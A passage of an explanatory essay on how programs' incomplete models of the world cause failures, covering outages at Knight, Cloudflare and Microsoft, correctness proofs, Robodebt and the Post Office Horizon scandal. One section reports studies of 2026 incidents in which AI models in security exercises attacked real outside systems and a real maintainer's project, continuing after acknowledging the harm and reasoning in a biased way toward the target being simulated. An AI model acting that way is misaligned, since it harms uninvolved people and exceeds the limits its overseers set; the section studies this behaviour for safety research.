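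Knight's technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. Reverting a bad update is usually safe, but the previous version contained Power Peg and flagged orders were still arriving, so these servers began to fail in the same way. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

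SNAFUcatchers list Knight among their examples of dark debt and add that such failures do not come from technical debt. Sculley and colleagues had used the same case to illustrate technical debt. Each description fits part of the case. Power Peg was ordinary leftover code that Knight could have deleted at any time in nine years, but the danger of combining it with a reused flag and a missed server stayed hidden until the market opened. Still, the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses. By NIST's count, the failure needed only two conditions, the old code and the flag, and sending a test order with the flag to each of the eight servers would have exposed it.

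### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, published a detailed account of its outage the same day (Cloudflare, 2025). The change that triggered the outage was an improvement, and nobody had forgotten to install anything.

Cloudflare uses an AI model to estimate whether a website visitor is a person or a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produced a file listing the features, or traits, that the model uses, and Cloudflare sent the file to every machine in its network. The query listed the columns of a table without specifying a database, which was safe as long as the account running it could see those columns in only one database.

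At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to let accounts see the columns of some underlying tables as well. The accounts already had access to those tables, and making that access explicit would allow finer control over what each user could do. But the query now also listed the same columns from a second database, and the duplicates made the file larger.

The software that read the file reserved memory for up to 200 features. Cloudflare used about 60, so the limit looked generous. The faulty file had more than 200, over three times the usual number, although Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size. The software detected the excess, but its programmers had not provided a way to continue after that error, so it crashed. They had trusted the file because Cloudflare's own systems produced it. Cloudflare distributed these files quickly to keep up with new bots, so the faulty one spread just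 as quickly. An older version of the software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites set to block bots could also block people.

The cause was hard to find because the engineers were updating the database gradually. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This was unusual for an internal error, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, so some of the team suspected an attack. The engineers stopped the faulty files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began.

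A test that changed only the permissions and counted the rows the query returned would have made the duplicates obvious. But to think of that test, someone would have had to treat a database permission as an input to bot detection.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Microsoft's outage was partly a first-order failure, because it involved a bug. But the bug had been deployed worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble, and it took several other events to turn it into an outage of about 24 hours. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes at length from Microsoft's preliminary report to its customers. Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) covers a public summary by Charles Lamanna, a senior Microsoft executive.

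In July, Microsoft updated its gateway servers, which carry traffic to services such as email, to fix an earlier problem. The update contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under certain loads, because too many processes were waiting for the same locked resource. Microsoft installed the update gradually over several weeks and saw no problems. It had also run load tests, but only on older, weaker hardware, which is normally the harder test because a weak server should reach its limits first. This defect affected the older machines less, perhaps because newer ones run more processes at once.

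The day before the main outage, an unrelated problem took nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. Microsoft says this had no effect on its own. Then, about 15 hours before the main outage, a failure in the messaging service Teams moved its traffic from one gateway system to another. Microsoft keeps two independent gateway systems of different designs so that one can take over from the other. But the gateway that took over also carried Microsoft's email service, so the failure in Teams put extra load on the gateway that email relied on.

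At the busiest time of day in the United States, servers began to stop responding, and Microsoft's traffic management redirected users to healthy ones. That is the right response when a server has a fault of its own, but here the load was causing the failures, so each redirection made the next failure more likely. If traffic is spread evenly, losing 14% of servers raises the load on each of the others by about 16% (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16). At the peak of the outage, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive, so with the same total traffic, each remaining server would have had to carry more than five times its usual load.

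Microsoft had also split its servers into regional groups, but another fault let the cascade spread between them. About three hours after a high-priority alert, engineers found that total traffic had not risen and that the remaining servers were taking on the load of the missing ones. The servers they brought back soon failed again when traffic returned.

NIST's method would probably have worked poorly here because the failure depended on load, timing and the order of events, the conditions Kuhn and colleagues warn about. A load test on newer hardware might have found the defect, but predicting the whole cascade would have been much harder.

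### Can organisations run such systems safely?

In response to Perrow's theory, some researchers argued that certain organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and studied examples including aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and firefighting teams. They attributed the low accident rates to agreement that safety matters as much as performance, a culture of reliability that lets people act locally within central rules, learning from near misses, and plenty of redundancy.

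Dulac and colleagues object that the systems in these studies are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, carefully limits handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work, which is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity.

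But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic. They argue that he considers only redundancy as a way to make systems safer, when designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Perrow is closer to this view than his critics suggest. He credits air traffic control with reducing both complexity and coupling, and in 2012 he recommended dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread. Both sides can therefore accept that the safest organisations often succeed by changing the system they run. They disagree about what good habits can achieve when the system stays complex and tightly coupled.

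Knight's failure best supports the high-reliability side, because the firm lacked several of the habits that side recommends. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC found that a procedure for monitoring the error emails could also have prevented the later disaster.

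Attention helped less at Cloudflare. According to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, later work by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld attributed reliability to "collective mindfulness", meaning what people in effective organisations do from moment to moment. Cloudflare's engineers began investigating within minutes and noticed both the fluctuating errors and the failed status page, but these signs led them to suspect an attack. The repairs Cloudflare announced rely more on design. It plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it would check a user's, and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network.

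Microsoft's outage is the hardest case for the high-reliability researchers because the company had followed some of their advice. It had installed the update gradually and kept a second gateway, but its redundancy helped spread the failure. Microsoft could have avoided testing only on older hardware, so the case doesn't prove that the outage was inevitable. Spare equipment is a safeguard only if it can carry the extra load and doesn't share the same defect.

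We can't tell from three outages how often organisations succeed, because all three are failures. Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage on this scale, and SNAFUcatchers report that without engineers constantly catching and repairing problems, internet services would stop working within a year, many within days. But a good record can also be partly luck. The company in the Apache incident avoided an outage partly because the automatic updater was broken on a few of its servers, so those servers never installed the faulty version.

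## Why a program's picture of the world is incomplete

The engineers at Knight, Cloudflare and Microsoft could have found their problems by examining their own systems. Other failures start with something outside the system that its designers never described. On 5 October 1960, the US missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat doubted the alarm because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

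Smith thinks that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. His reasons apply to almost any program that acts on the world.

### Why a proof is not enough

The argument has four premises:

1. Programs act through domain models. A program works on explicit descriptions of the world, and its designers choose the terms. In the domain model behind a traffic light, for instance, a vehicle might be a certain amount of metal above a detector.
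2. Domain models must leave things out. A program that controls drug doses, for example, may need the patient's weight but not their taste in music.
3. Action meets the whole world. The drug goes into a real body, including everything about that body for which the program has no record.
4. A proof of correctness relates a program to its specification. People write both in the terms of the same domain model, so the proof can't reveal whether that model fits the world.

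A program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. If the designers at Thule had written a formal specification, they would have described only the radar echoes and missiles they had thought of. They would have left the moon out of the specification, as they did out of the program, so the program would have met its specification and still mistaken the moon's echoes for missiles.

The factoring program that returned 1 × 14 also met its specification, but the specification did not match the intention behind it, and a single test exposed the error. At Thule the domain model did not match the world, and tests are less help in finding that kind of error. Smith points out that programmers build simulations from the same domain model as the program, so a simulated attack on the Thule system would have contained missiles but no moon. Only real use tests whether the model fits the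 world, and nobody wants to rely on real use to test a missile defence.

For these reasons Smith wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He still thought them useful, because people who try to write one have to state their domain model explicitly and often notice simple mistakes. But they can't state everything. He imagined a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees, uses at most 200 watts and costs less than $100 to make. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a machine that fires projectiles whenever someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would violate them when unplugged. People use common sense to interpret what a contract leaves out, but the programs of 1985 had no common sense.

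In *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), Mary Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the path from the world to the program into more steps. People start with a need and write a requirement that stands in for it. Engineers translate the requirement into a specification, and programmers turn that into code. A proof normally covers only the step from specification to code, and information can be lost in any of the earlier steps. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just gathered all its instrument readings in a central control room. The company had less control than it expected, because experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from smells and changes in sound as they walked around the plant. A sensor designer who relied on the written requirements would not have learned that smell mattered.

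### Ladkin's objections

In a detailed reply to Smith's argument, Peter Ladkin accepts that it may be impossible to show precisely that a missile-warning system matches its users' intentions, but he denies that this is true of computer systems in general.

Ladkin's main complaint is about the word "model". A scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel is a replica, and some of its properties, such as its weight, differ from those of the real aircraft. An abstraction, by contrast, only leaves things out. The sentence "my jacket is red" is exactly true even though it omits the jacket's size. Smith wrote that every abstraction does some violence to its subject, but Ladkin finds no argument for this.

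Ladkin is right that an incomplete description can be perfectly accurate, but a warning system also draws a conclusion from its description. At Thule, it was true that the radar had received strong echoes. Inferring missiles from them was safe only if nothing else could produce such echoes, and that depended on things the description left out.

Ladkin also borrows an argument that the philosopher George Berkeley used against John Locke. If programmers could know the world only through models, they could never judge whether a model resembled it. Since they sometimes can, they must have some direct access to the world, and they could write what they find there straight into the specification. This shows that people can find and repair gaps in a model, which Smith's diagram of program, model and world might seem to rule out. They may still miss a gap, as the designers at Thule did when they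 failed to account for the moon, which they had seen many times.

Ladkin's most successful objection is a counterexample, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. Its requirement is purely mathematical, so there is no gap between its domain model and its subject. The hardware can break, but the specification can allow for that by requiring that the answer is right unless the hardware has failed. Engineers can treat human operators similarly, by proving that the system behaves well if the operators follow their instructions. As an example, Ladkin cites his work on formally specifying parts of an Airbus A320 crew manual.

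The counterexample refutes the claim that no system can have a complete proof, although Smith had already exempted mathematics as a subject in which models cause little trouble. For other systems, a conditional specification leaves it uncertain whether the condition holds. A programmer could prove that the pharmacy's program always reorders insulin in time if every box marked "in stock" is in the branch and fit to sell. That theorem could be true, and the customer would still have gone home without insulin. The pharmacy program's requirements are not as clean as those of the divisor program. Ladkin agrees that requirements are the weak point, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how many systems have requirements that clean.

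### What testers found in proved software

Smith reported in 1985 that researchers could prove the correctness of programs of up to several hundred lines. Ladkin saw no reason in principle why they should stop there, and researchers have since moved on to larger programs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems with codebases of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, each with a proof that a computer had checked step by step. In a distributed system, several servers cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data, by following a set of rules called a protocol.

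The team found 16 bugs. None was in a protocol, although the team searched for more than eight months and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces, because its programmers had assumed that the operating system would always deliver a request whole. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs. The remaining two were in specifications. One specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, even if the network duplicated a message.

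Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the team may have missed other bugs. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the code they covered, and the bugs were mostly at the boundary between that code and everything outside it, which includes the network cable. Engineers know that networks lose and duplicate messages, so they can describe this behaviour and extend the proof to cover it. This moves the boundary outwards but does not remove it.

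A case from April 2026 follows the same pattern with more tests. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing a file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on the program, many with deliberately malformed files. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The Lean (2026) release notes record a fix on 14 April.

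Even a proof checker can contain errors. In July, Lean (2026) announced a repair to its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Before the repair, a maliciously constructed program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. An independent checker did not have this error but had another, and the discoverer showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

Errors in the proofs and specifications are more serious for users, who tend to rely on the word "verified". Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose makers advertise formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Cryspen, which works on one of the libraries, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified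 code. By April, however, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (assumptions from which false statements follow). If those findings are right, Cryspen's statement no longer holds for the wider set of projects.

A proof checker can't catch a wrong specification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification in cryptography, notes that a proof of a misstated theorem passes the check and establishes nothing. Careful teams state what they trust without proof. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists the compiler, the behaviour of any code that calls the verified code, and the match between the formal specification and the published standard, which people have to review by hand.

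*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) applies this to trust boundaries, the lines between data that a program can rely on and data that it must check. If a specification puts the boundary in the wrong place, a proof that the program meets the specification will not reveal the mistake. Cloudflare's engineers, who trusted their own feature file, could have proved that their software handled every file with up to 200 features, and the proof would still have been sound on the day of the outage. The article's partial answer, similar to Smith's concession, is that writing a specification forces people to state their trust boundaries earlier than they otherwise would, so they have a chance to notice a bad one.

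### Four kinds of gap

The gaps between a domain model and the world arise in different ways, and they need different repairs.

An **omission** occurs when the domain model has no place for something that matters. Smith mentions that cyclists often get stuck at automatic traffic lights because a bicycle contains too little metal to trigger the detector. He once saw a tractor halfway across a junction when the light for the crossing traffic turned green, because the system's designers had assumed faster vehicles. Omissions are hard to find by looking through a program's records because the program has no record of what was left out. Somebody has to notice that something is missing before they can add it.

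A program can have a record of something but put it in the **wrong category**, as when the pharmacist had to leave crushed boxes "in stock". William Kent's *Data and Reality*, a 1978 book on databases, is largely about how hard it is to choose categories. In a library, "book" can mean a work or one of five copies of that work on the shelf, and a database that treats them as the same thing can't record that one copy is missing. Names cause similar trouble. In *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names*, the programmer Patrick McKenzie lists assumptions that databases often contain, such as that everyone has exactly one full name and that it never changes.

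The blog post *Model error* describes one such mistake, which came to light in 2025. While Mike Waltz, later the US national security adviser, was helping Donald Trump's election campaign, a colleague texted him the contents of an email from the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, including Goldberg's phone number. By the White House's account, Waltz's iPhone suggested saving the number under the colleague's name. The software's designers had assumed that contact details in a message belong to its sender. Goldberg later ended up in a private group chat of senior officials.

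Wrong categories can also spread through large bodies of data. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 30.9% of scientific articles with supplementary gene lists in Excel contained errors in gene names, because spreadsheets can convert gene names into other values, such as dates. It also traces missed invitations to breast screening in England to a mismatch between the definitions of age in the national service specifications and in the computer system.

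A program's data can be **stale**, meaning that it was accurate once but the world has changed. One of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, Chapar, sent updates between servers over a connection that doesn't guarantee delivery. If a message was lost, users of the receiving server never saw that update. The server could also hold back later updates that depended on it, and go on returning old values. Adding more categories would not have helped, because the record lacked only the latest change. The fix is for each server to confirm the messages it receives, so that the sender can resend any that were lost.

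**Finite precision.** A computer usually stores a number in a fixed number of binary digits, so some numbers are too large to fit and others must be rounded. Bernardi and colleagues give two nearly identical programs that multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 30. The Haskell program returns the correct 33-digit answer. The OCaml program returns 458,793,068,007,522,304 because the answer doesn't fit into OCaml's ordinary integers and the program discards the excess. The error in Lean's runtime was similar. To reserve memory for n bytes of data, it added 24 to n. If n was the largest number that fits into 64 binary digits, the sum wrapped around to 23.

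Rounding errors are smaller but can accumulate. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so the count was exact. To convert the count to seconds, the program multiplied it by one tenth. But one tenth has no finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. In binary it is 0.000110011001100…, with 0011 repeating forever.

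The program kept 23 binary digits after the point and dropped the rest. With 23 digits, it could store only multiples of 1/2²³, or 1/8,388,608. One tenth is 838,860.8 of these units, so the program used 838,860 of them and lost 0.8 of a unit:

0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second.

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second. The total error was therefore

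3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels about 1,700 metres per second, so it covers about 580 metres in 0.34 seconds. The radar searched for the missile more than 500 metres from where it was.

A consistently slow clock would have done little harm, because the program tracks a missile using the short time between two radar readings, and nearly equal errors cancel when it subtracts one time from the other. But as the mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992, programmers had introduced a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the code but not others, so the errors no longer cancelled. The designers had also expected the battery to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. After eight hours, the error would have been less than 0.03 seconds. The disaster at Dhahran therefore resulted from a combination of finite precision, an incomplete code update and an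 outdated assumption about how the battery would be used.

Of the four kinds, proofs handle finite precision best. Programmers know how many digits a number has, so they can include this in the domain model and prove that no sum overflows. They can do the same for stale data as far as they can describe how messages get lost. Proofs help least with omissions, because a person has to think of something, such as the moon, before writing a theorem about it.

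### Two formal limits

Programmers can keep adding detail to a domain model. Two mathematical results bear on whether they could ever finish, though each holds only under certain conditions.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied control in machines and living things, set out the law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose that a system can face D different disturbances, that its controller has R different responses, and that, for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then the controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With eight disturbances and two responses, the controller has to use the same response for at least four disturbances, so at least four outcomes remain. To hold the system to a single outcome, it would need eight responses.

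The law concerns responses, but the domain model limits these too. A program can't respond differently to two situations that look identical in its records. If it sorts eight disturbances under two labels and always treats the same label in the same way, it can use at most two responses, even if its designers gave it a hundred. The pharmacy's program could reorder or not, but crushed and saleable boxes had the same status, so it could not base that choice on the damage.

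Fortunately, the condition about different outcomes often fails. If a branch keeps 30 undamaged boxes of insulin and sells a few each week, customers get their medicine whether the staff crush one box or five. Spare stock makes several disturbances lead to the same outcome, so a crude domain model is good enough. *Model error* quotes a well-known principle from Ashby and Roger Conant, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The principle doesn't require a detailed model. In their theorem, a regulator is a "model" if its responses roughly correspond to the system's states, as a thermostat's do.

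The other result concerns a program that tries to represent a world containing the program itself. Suppose its memory has n binary digits and so can be in 2ⁿ states. The world contains this memory and at least one other thing, such as a lamp that can be on or off whatever the memory holds. The world then has at least 2 × 2ⁿ possible states. With three digits, the memory has eight states and the world has at least sixteen. The program can't have a different record for every state of the world, so at least two states must share a record.

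This argument requires that the memory is finite, that the rest of the world can vary independently of it, and that a "full" representation means a different record for every possible state. A program can still describe itself, and programmers have long written short programs that print their own complete text. A program can also represent any particular fact, such as the state of the lamp, if it stores less detail about something else. The two results show only that a domain model can't become complete, so its designers have to choose what to leave out. They don't explain why the pharmacy's program lacked a status for crushed boxes, which a programmer could have added in minutes.

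### Do learned AI models escape?

Smith was writing about programs whose categories people choose by hand. Modern AI models learn theirs from data, which removes some of the gaps, and they supply much of the common sense that Smith found missing in the software of 1985. A language model can read the note "four boxes crushed" even if the stock program has no status for crushed boxes. If the Thule designers had asked a current AI model what besides missiles might reflect their radar signals, it would probably have mentioned the moon.

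But his second premise, that a description has to leave things out, applies whoever writes the description. An AI model has a finite memory and works only from the inputs people connect to it. If nobody writes the note about the crushed boxes, the model's inputs will show twelve boxes in stock, just as the program's do. Its training data also have gaps. Shaw argues that the unspoken knowledge behind a system, such as why its designers made a particular choice, leaves only a faint "digital shadow" in the written record. She reports that researchers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to analyze existing programs. They largely succeeded in recovering the modules and the dependencies between them, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that had led to those structures.

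AI models also make the remaining gaps harder to inspect. Anyone can read the pharmacy program's list of three statuses and ask where damaged boxes go. An AI model has no such list, so its developers have to infer its categories from its behaviour.

### Evidence that AI models set aside

Smith recounts that an operator in the US missile-warning system once loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that happened to go into live service. For some tense moments, people mistook the simulation for a real attack. In 2026, AI models made the reverse mistake and treated something real as a simulation.

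In September of that year, the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. At first this looks like an ordinary gap, in which people gave the models a false description of their surroundings and the models acted on it.

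Anthropic offered much the same explanation in July, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It has since withdrawn that explanation, largely because of what it learned about Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of this model each result it had received during the exercise, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Mythos 5 was therefore able to interpret the evidence, but it rarely did so while pursuing the task.

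The researchers also replayed parts of the exercise with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with these signs, up from about 11% without them. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as often as before. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it anyway.

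The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. The model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). Researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation for the technical report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Like many AI models on long tasks, Mythos 5 worked from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person and that the internet connection was real.

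After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack worked much better than adding the facts behind that prohibition, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

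Anthropic's results differ on one point. When its researchers added a line saying outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The results may differ because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result, while AISI put its edits in a summary that also contained older, conflicting material. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. The two groups also studied different incidents, so they may have found different behaviour.

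Both groups suspect that the AI model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Ordinary confusion should also have produced some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

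This evidence about motives is indirect. It relies heavily on what the AI model wrote, which may not reflect what produced its actions. Anthropic also found no single cause in the model's training. The follow-up experiments were simulations too, which AI models sometimes recognise. In a set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of its runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models also noted far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

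An incomplete picture of the world is enough to explain what happened at Thule and in the pharmacy. The pharmacy's program only compared the recorded number of insulin boxes with ten, so it would have ordered more if the record had been correct. But correct information about Mythos 5's surroundings often changed its answers without changing its actions, probably in part because it pursued the task so strongly. That tendency also matters for specification gaming.

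## When incomplete records decide about people

Suppose a manager from head office compares the pharmacy's insulin with the program's list after the customer complains. The program shows twelve boxes, but the refrigerator holds only the four crushed ones. A manager who knows about shelf 99 can clear up the difference by phoning the other branch, but one who assumes the list is right will conclude that eight boxes are missing and that the pharmacist may have stolen them.

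Both managers have the same record, but the second has shifted the burden of proof. Normally, whoever alleges a debt or a theft must show that it happened. If an institution treats its own record as proof, the accused has to show that the record is wrong, and the evidence they need is often what the record leaves out. The pharmacist may have no paperwork for the loan, because the staff kept track of it by moving the boxes to shelf 99.

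### Robodebt

The Australian government shifted the burden of proof in this way for hundreds of thousands of people. Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it tried to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits dating as far back as the financial year 2010–11. How much benefit a person could receive depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme's designers filled this gap with "income averaging", which spreads the total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

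Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging gives them an income of

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight.

Under an invented rule, a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight without penalty and loses 60 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The program therefore calculates that the benefit should have been lower by

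(1,000 − 150) × 0.60 = A$510 a fortnight.

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$6,630, but the person owes nothing. The annual total and the arithmetic are both correct, and averaging would have given the right answer if the person had earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. Averaging fails for people whose work is seasonal or casual, or who lose a job partway through the year, and these are common reasons for claiming benefits.

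An averaged income figure does little harm if officials use it only as a reason to look more closely. Before Robodebt, officials used mismatches between tax and benefit records to choose cases for review, and could then ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the claimant instead. If the claimant didn't reply or couldn't supply the fortnightly details, the program generally used the average. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from more than five years earlier, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed.

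The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme's method of averaging did not produce accurate results. Holmes called the method "patently unreliable" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The Commission described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

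According to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*, the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Not everyone paid, but The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The Australian Government's statement welcoming the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

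The government's own lawyers warned from the start, in late 2014, that averaging would not comply with social security law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants had no easy way to learn of them. A person could therefore win an appeal without affecting anyone else's debt. The Commission also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, which should have provided an outside check.

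The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The next year, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Robodebt's program drew a false conclusion from accurate totals, whereas some of the UK Post Office's records were themselves false. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, to record transactions and calculate how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Subpostmasters ran most branches as their own businesses, under contracts that made them responsible for many kinds of loss. If a branch held less than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually demanded the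 difference from the subpostmaster. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

One of Horizon's bugs is named after Dalmellington, a village in Scotland. When a subpostmaster tried to confirm a delivery of cash, the screen could freeze. Each time the subpostmaster then pressed "enter", Horizon recorded the same delivery again without any sign on the screen. Horizon therefore showed more cash than had arrived, and at Dalmellington the difference was £24,000. The bug had affected dozens of other branches.

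A subpostmaster who disputed such a shortfall in court also had to contend with a rule in England and Wales that the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until Parliament changed the law in 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the side relying on a computer's records to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended dropping section 69, partly on the ground that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from data-entry mistakes. The Dalmellington bug was not obvious at once and did not come from a data-entry mistake.

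In principle a defendant can rebut the presumption, but to do so a subpostmaster needed evidence that Horizon had gone wrong. The error logs and reports from other branches belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Defendants often couldn't obtain that evidence until someone questioned Horizon, which the court wouldn't do without evidence of a fault.

The presumption is also weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, even if a system is very reliable. A hypothetical network of 10,000 branches that each close their accounts 12 times a year produces 120,000 sets of accounts. If the software creates a false shortfall in one set in 10,000, it is right 99.99% of the time but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 12, half of all shortfalls are false. A court that knows only that the software is nearly always right might think a shortfall almost certainly means theft, when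 a software error is just as likely.

A subpostmaster who knew of other false shortfalls would have had reason to suspect the software. But many later testified that when they called the Post Office's helpline, staff told them nobody else was having such problems. Subpostmasters worked in separate branches and saw only their own accounts, and those accused of theft had good reason not to tell their neighbours. The bugs also affected only some branches, and only intermittently, so each shortfall could look like one person's mistake or crime. Staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare the cases.

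The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first part of the public inquiry's final report, which covers the scandal's human impact and compensation. The harm ranged from having to repay small sums to imprisonment. About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and the Inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted people, as Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

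Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024, but the presumption behind them still seems to apply. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it. In September 2026, the ministry's page still listed this as a closed call for evidence and showed no response.

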